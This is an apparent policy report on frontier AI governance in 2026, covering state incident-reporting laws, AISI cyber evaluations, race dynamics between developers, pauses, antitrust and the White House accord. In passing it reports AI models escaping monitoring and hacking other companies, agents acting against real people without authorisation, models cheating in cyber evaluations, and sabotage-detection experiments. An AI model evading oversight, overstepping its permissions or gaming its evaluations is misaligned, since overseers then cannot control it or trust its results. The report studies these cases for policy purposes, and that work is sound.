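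The summaries matter most for automated research, because a developer that keeps a model in-house doesn't have to publish a report on it. New York's version is probably the better of the two. Its new office can write rules and ask for more reports, and the large developers share its running costs.

Both laws define a reportable incident narrowly. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it even if no one is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the 2026 incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked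 other companies.

The penalties are also small. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to them. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue must report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on internal use to the Department of Commerce and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Unlike the two state laws, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.

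### Employees who speak up

A company decides what goes into its own reports, so a government also needs to hear from the staff. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from taking concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

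This strongly protects a small group, the staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Automating AI research is legal, so the general law may not help much. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, dangers to the public or violations of law.

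### What state testing has delivered

Government testers can find out what a model does without relying on what its developer says, provided the developer gives them access or the weights are open. AISI has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and has assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it has to chain many steps together to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that one 32-step range, "The Last Ones", would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before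 April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI drew on this result when it advised organisations to attend to the basics: security updates, access controls, sound configuration and logging.

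The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the model's capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various benchmarks. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better, because two equally able models would differ by three or more successes by chance about a quarter of the time. But a government has more to worry about if two companies have models this capable than if only one does.

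AISI also tracks the trend by estimating how long each task in its narrower test suite would take a human expert, then calculating the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models have since beaten that trend. The suite can barely measure these models' abilities. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited its computation. In response, AISI started work on harder tests with active defences. It says the trend helps governments prepare and informs work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

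The most useful figure for officials may be the delay before such abilities become available to download, because it gives defenders a rough deadline. AISI found in the summer that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Neither of the spring evaluations mentions a developer delaying or changing a release because of the results. The evaluations informed public advice and the design of later tests, which is a modest result, although AISI may tell ministers more in private. Testing also carries risks. In July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI exercise, and AISI has since changed its security. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so high scores may need checking.

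### Powers Washington already has, and one it could add

The US government could quickly demand some information under existing law, though whether it does depends on who is president. Marsh thinks Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence, would probably allow officials to compile a detailed account of the computing power in the country. President Biden used the same act in his 2023 executive order on AI to require reports on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

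Marsh also proposes that Congress create a Joint Select Committee on AGI, a small group of the best-informed members of both houses with specialist staff. It would spend two years investigating what the companies are doing and how the United States should prepare for rapid progress. It could hold hearings and subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information. He considers the existing committees too big and overburdened to do this. He also sees Congress's mix of members as a safeguard against concentrated power, since the White House could more easily keep what it learned to itself.

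The committee would cost little and end automatically. But party leaders would probably choose its members, and might value loyalty over knowledge. Two years may also be too short. A committee that started in 2027 would close in 2029, before the events it was meant to prepare for if slower forecasts are right. Acting on its findings would then depend on a Congress that passes few laws.

### Measuring automated AI research

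*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Many concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation widens the gap if AI agents produce more work than people can check. It could also narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for checking, though a company might use that time to make its models more capable instead.

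Some of the measures come from experiments. For example, a company could instruct an AI agent to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its systems and record the percentage of attempts that its monitoring catches. Others come from staff surveys, time-tracking software, or a count of defects in AI-written work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect four measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. The table gives a drawback for each, and the last two are inferences.

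| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether people still make the important choices | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research | Whether the research needs closer supervision | AI systems may hide their attempts |
| How a company divides its compute between activities | Whether AI agents are doing more of the research | Agents may use more compute without achieving more |
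| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices and salaries also change the ratio |

The number of researchers a company employs is easier to measure, but it could be badly misleading. As long as a few essential tasks still need people, AI makes those people more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting measures together. For example, a rise in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written work were rising too.

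For now, most of the figures come from the developers themselves. They choose what to count and when to publish, and can leave out results that make them look weak. Outside measurements do not always agree with theirs. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later, heavily redacted work inside Anthropic does point to an acceleration.

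Even an honestly reported figure may be hard to act on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues do not specify when automation becomes excessive, and that Anthropic publishes several measures without a threshold that would trigger limits. An official who learned that AI agents did 40% of a company's research last quarter, up from 30%, would still not know whether to call the company, alert the White House or do nothing.

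### People who can interpret the reports

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff on its proposed budget of $84 million. The budget comes to about $457,000 per person, but it also has to pay for computing and outside contracts. The Institute cares even more about CAISI's autonomy. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, so that a warning is not delayed inside a department.

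The obvious obstacle to hiring AI specialists is pay, since Marsh notes that federal salaries, even under special hiring rules, are lower than what they can earn elsewhere, including at nonprofits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which continue to pay most of their salaries. Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants directly. The Defense Production Act allows for an executive reserve, which could become a corps of AI specialists whom the government calls up when it needs them. These options are faster than reforming federal pay, but temporary staff take their knowledge with them when they leave.

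Marsh would concentrate the new people in the White House and the Commerce Department, in small teams with broad responsibilities. He warns that narrow jobs under managers who know little about AI would waste scarce talent and deter applicants. He also warns against hiring only people who share the administration's politics or its leaders' exact view of AI.

Dependence on industry is harder to avoid, because so many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months. Former company staff know where problems are likely to be, but they may share their old employer's assumptions or hope to return. Marsh adds that some people who seek influence over AI strategy want power, or want superintelligence whether or not it is safe. Recruiting from companies, universities and nonprofits at least means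 that staff won't all share the same biases. A rule against assessing a former employer's models would protect independence more, but it would keep some experts from working on the systems they know best.

### When the information does not help

A compute threshold may miss dangerous models. At the rates of efficiency gain that Barnett cites, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could take between about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations next year. The developer of the new model would have no obligations under the California and New York laws, even if the model were just as dangerous. The threshold also excludes the compute that a trained model uses when it runs, which can improve its performance considerably.

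California's legislators anticipated that the definitions in their law would need updating. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but it cannot make them. New York's threshold is also set in statute. The updatable definitions that Winter and Bullock favour would be faster to correct.

An accurate report can also reach a competent official who has no power to act on it. Neither state law lets the receiving office stop a training run or a release because of a report, whereas the EU has stronger enforcement powers. The state offices can pass incident reports to other agencies, and officials can call the company. That may be enough if the company cooperates, but otherwise the government may only get a better record of what went wrong.

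### Burden and secrecy

Companies have serious reasons to resist these duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that New York's law creates another distinct state standard. If many more states did the same, a developer could spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to notify and on what form. Reporting may also penalise careful companies, since those that look harder for problems will find more to report. A government office that held regular summaries from every large developer would also be an attractive target for spies.

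Both laws limit this burden by exempting models below the compute threshold and accepting technical documents that many companies already publish. Either state can also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, though New York would still ask for a copy.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the public has no right to see incident reports or internal-use summaries. The Institute for Progress says most leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the general technical trends, so publishing them would be unlikely to shift the balance between the two countries. It would withhold details of breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. It also opposes legally requiring companies to publish technical measures of automation, and would limit compulsory publication to risk management.

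These replies deal with commercial secrets better than with espionage. California requires "all necessary precautions" to limit access to internal-use reports, and New York requires "all reasonable precautions", but neither law sets a security standard. Industry-wide totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would reveal less if stolen. But they could also hide that one company has automated far more of its research than the others, which is what a government most needs to notice.

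## Getting competing developers to hold back together

A developer can choose to slow down even where no government has the power to make it. The leaders of several developers say they want the whole industry to slow down, but their companies have mostly kept building more capable models. These leaders may be sincere and still fear falling behind a less careful rival.

### Why careful developers still hurry

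*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

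Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking pays when

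s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1. If it goes above Δ/e, the follower overtakes it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance to 20%. Halving the lead instead lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance to 80%. Both teams are rational and know the odds, and both would be better off if the leader could be completely safe. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

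Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
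| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Danger usually increases with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. There are exceptions, for example when skill matters little and enmity is low. It can then be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

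The result about information counts against asking developers to disclose more. But the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This makes sense, since a firm can hardly respond to an advance it can't see. Disclosure probably helps more when it shows what a rival is doing about safety than when it only shows how close the rival is.

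*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The players were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a race than of how large the effect is at OpenAI or Google.

### What a promise changes

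Armstrong and colleagues do not model promises, but promises are easy to add to the example. The table keeps the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and rounds the follower's safety up slightly.

| Arrangement | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader promises 0.5 | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only the leader promises 1 | Follower | 0.8 | 20% |
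| A law requires at least 0.5 from both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Both promise 1 and keep the promise | Leader | 1 | 0% |
| Both promise 1 and the follower cheats | Follower | 0.8 | 20% |

A modest promise of care by the leader alone increases the danger, because the follower overtakes while taking even less care than the leader would have taken without the promise. A law holding both developers to the same standard halves the danger. The follower's level of care can't fall below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own to 0.7 and still win.

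In the third row, a leader that insists on complete safety loses the race but greatly reduces the danger, because the follower can then win without taking many risks. This counts against the common claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing. However, this result assumes that the follower takes only as much risk as it needs to win, and a real rival might be far more careless.

Joint promises are fragile because the follower gets more from cheating (almost 0.8) than from keeping the promise (0.5), as the last two rows show.

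### Safety policies and conditional promises

A published safety policy sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the model, the policy raises one team's safety level, but the team abandons it if it judges that losing the race would be too harmful. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the formula predicts, since the level of safety a team can maintain depends on its lead, and it means that the policy offers the least protection when the race is closest.

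Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks good policies spread anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. In terms of the model, precautions then help a team compete, so they lower its score less. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which isn't worth it if even the best current practice is inadequate.

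A developer can avoid the risk of slowing down alone by promising to slow down only if others do. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic attached. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Unless somebody arranges for such conditions to be met, every developer could make this kind of promise and keep it without ever slowing down.

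A developer can show rivals that an agreement is possible by promising to hold back if they do too. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back in 2026, but each acted alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had paused some training after the company's AI agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI gave more detail in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, after further incidents. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei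 calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's delay in November. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
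| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until confident in additional safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | The initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |
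| November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in research on later models | 14 days after training |

These pauses show that frontier developers can interrupt valuable work at short notice, at least when they fear for their own systems. They are weaker evidence of coordination, because each company chose what to stop, for how long and what would count as enough progress. Writing at the time, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the lull to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but adds that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

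Anthropic's November delay was a more deliberate sacrifice. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means making a model reliably do what its developers intend. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

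Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up about half of it. Google did not reciprocate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The releases show that Anthropic slowed down without any assurance that its rivals would too. Google may not have taken advantage of the delay, though, because three of the models could have been ready long before and the last came out on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the delay.

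### Shared thresholds and industry bodies

A shared threshold is a test result at which every participating developer must act. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that uses such a threshold. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

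In the model, the scheme replaces a vague promise to be careful with a minimum standard that applies to everyone. It could also make restraint less burdensome, since nobody has to stop until a specific danger appears. The scheme fails if the tests miss the danger, if a developer trains its model to pass them, or if companies can't agree which models are similar. A company that hides a failed test can also carry on while its rivals comply.

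Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious threshold in November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says they want shared limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and want developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each one. There is no agreed scale for such limits, so checking them would be harder than checking whether a model can complete a particular cyberattack.

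In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. It could make safety levels visible and perhaps reduce enmity by getting rivals used to working together. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The body's weakness is that it depends on companies joining and staying. InfoCom reports that Amodei says the public may be at risk if even one company withdraws from its voluntary commitments.

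### From a letter to a proposed law

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter that prompted the Institute for Progress's recommendations, says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development deliberately. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wanted an international effort to develop these tools.

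The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That could matter because real companies, unlike the developers in the model, may not know how much their rivals mind losing. A company that overestimates its rivals' enmity may rush because of a partly imaginary threat.

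Governments can make the request themselves. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a request gives each company some reason to expect the others to comply and an excuse to give its investors, but it does not change what a company gains by refusing. Officials who can threaten consequences have more influence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and pressure from US officials led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. According to Fortune, the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions concerned who could use finished models, so they would not necessarily have slowed developers' internal research with them.

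In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training altogether. He proposes embedding evaluators in every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democracies, and then talks with authoritarian governments.

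Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The November delay partly addresses that criticism, though it lasts weeks, whereas Amodei had written about years.

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote that Amodei was right, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. Hassabis supported the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model because of safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. None of the four offered to slow down by a stated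 amount. The voluntary White House accord followed later that month, but by early December there were no new laws.

On 30 November Amodei published the outline of a statute. It would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, submit to independent tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

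Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length holds, a 14-day wait would limit a company to doing research with models that can handle tasks about 8% shorter than its newest model can. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the tasks would be 32% to 43% shorter. Even the longer wait would only slow automated research, because older models would still be available for it.

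Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If nobody can yet align such systems, developing them more carefully only postpones the disaster. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down somewhat and probably keep its lead. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since an objection based on China would not apply to it.

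Mowshowitz supports the proposed rules but doubts they would have much force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy. In the model, a statute works because the follower cannot go below the minimum. If a company can meet the minimum on paper while cutting corners, the law slows its honest competitors and the danger may rise, as it does when only the leader makes a modest promise.

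### When antitrust law forbids a slowdown

A voluntary agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few types without hearing any justification. Those types usually include agreements to restrict output, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

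The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Companies face little risk if each decides for itself to pause under public pressure, because there is no agreement. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Felstead considers a version in between, where each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal contract to stop, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A clear commitment, a duty to notify rivals, checks and penalties all make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

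Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. A society of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, to the possible detriment of paying subscribers.

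Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Current and former antitrust officials are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

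Kanter's point applies better to joint research and warnings about attacks than to a slowdown. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, both of which a pause would have to control.

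Several remedies are available:

- The two agencies could publish guidance saying when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. This is quick, but it would not bind state attorneys general.
- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view before they start. This suits a narrow plan better than an open-ended one.
- Congress could protect defined kinds of safety cooperation by statute, perhaps on the model of its law on sharing cyber threats, as an earlier article in Lawfare suggests.
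- Congress could order developers to stop at specified thresholds. Obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

Felstead considers the last remedy the cleanest and the least likely in the near term. It also does best in the race model, because it binds companies that would refuse to sign any agreement. In the meantime, a narrow legal protection for talks seems worth having, provided it excludes discussion of prices and customers and expires unless Congress renews it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, would not trust the companies even that far. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and prefer structured safety talks.

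### Who gains from a slower race

Opponents suspect that pacing mainly protects the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that only large developers can absorb. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects such rules to stifle new companies and worries about what will happen to open models.

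The race model gives the critics some support. In the worked example, complete safety on both sides raises the leader's payoff by 0.6 and the follower's by only 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues also find that fewer teams usually mean less danger, which a large company could cite to defend almost any barrier to entry. But both teams gain from cooperating, and so would everyone outside the race who might suffer in a disaster. A commercial motive is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

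Exemptions would answer part of Sacks's complaint. Amodei wants to regulate frontier companies, and under a compute threshold like those in California and New York, a firm that adapts a small model for its customers would have few obligations. The burden would still fall on a newcomer when it began to threaten the leaders, so Congress could phase in the duties or help pay for the first audits. However, some safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly open-weight ones, and each exemption leaves more of them unregulated.

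The waiting period could even work against incumbents. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, a follower could use a slightly weaker model for AI research immediately, while the leader had to wait up to 90 days. This would shrink the lead, which critics of Anthropic might welcome. In the race model, though, a smaller lead means less safety, so it would be better to require the wait for every model above a fixed level of capability.

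## Checking developers' promises from outside

A developer that hears a rival promise a waiting period has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose one company says it will test its models carefully before release. Another says that a named laboratory will run a named test on each finished model and publish the result within 30 days, and that it will not sell a model that fails. Nobody could ever catch the first company breaking its promise. To check a promise, outsiders need five things:

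1. A stated standard, clear enough that two people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether the company met it.
2. Access to the models, records and staff that can supply the evidence.
3. An independent assessor, who loses nothing by reporting bad news.
4. Publication, at least of the conclusion and of what the assessor could not examine.
5. A consequence if the company fails.

A scheme can fail completely if it lacks just one of these, even if the others are strong. For example, an excellent assessor can't assess anything without access.

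### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four things each company agreed to do:

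- Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls.
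- Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The audit standard is the weakest part. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". But the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control meets this standard. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. None of the four points specifies what the auditor may see or requires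 anyone to publish the findings, and unfavorable findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and added dates, which CNA (2026) quotes from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance.

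Dates help outsiders check the promises, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. The order is odd, though, because auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. A board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, with little from the auditor to read. The standards are also internal, so six companies could end up with six different sets.

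A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it never had would risk a lawsuit. A promise to "aim to" do something is much harder to sue over. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence lead the task force, but Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

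Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators before the December meeting and linked this step to the accord. Their arrangements go well beyond what the accord says.

### Evaluators inside the company

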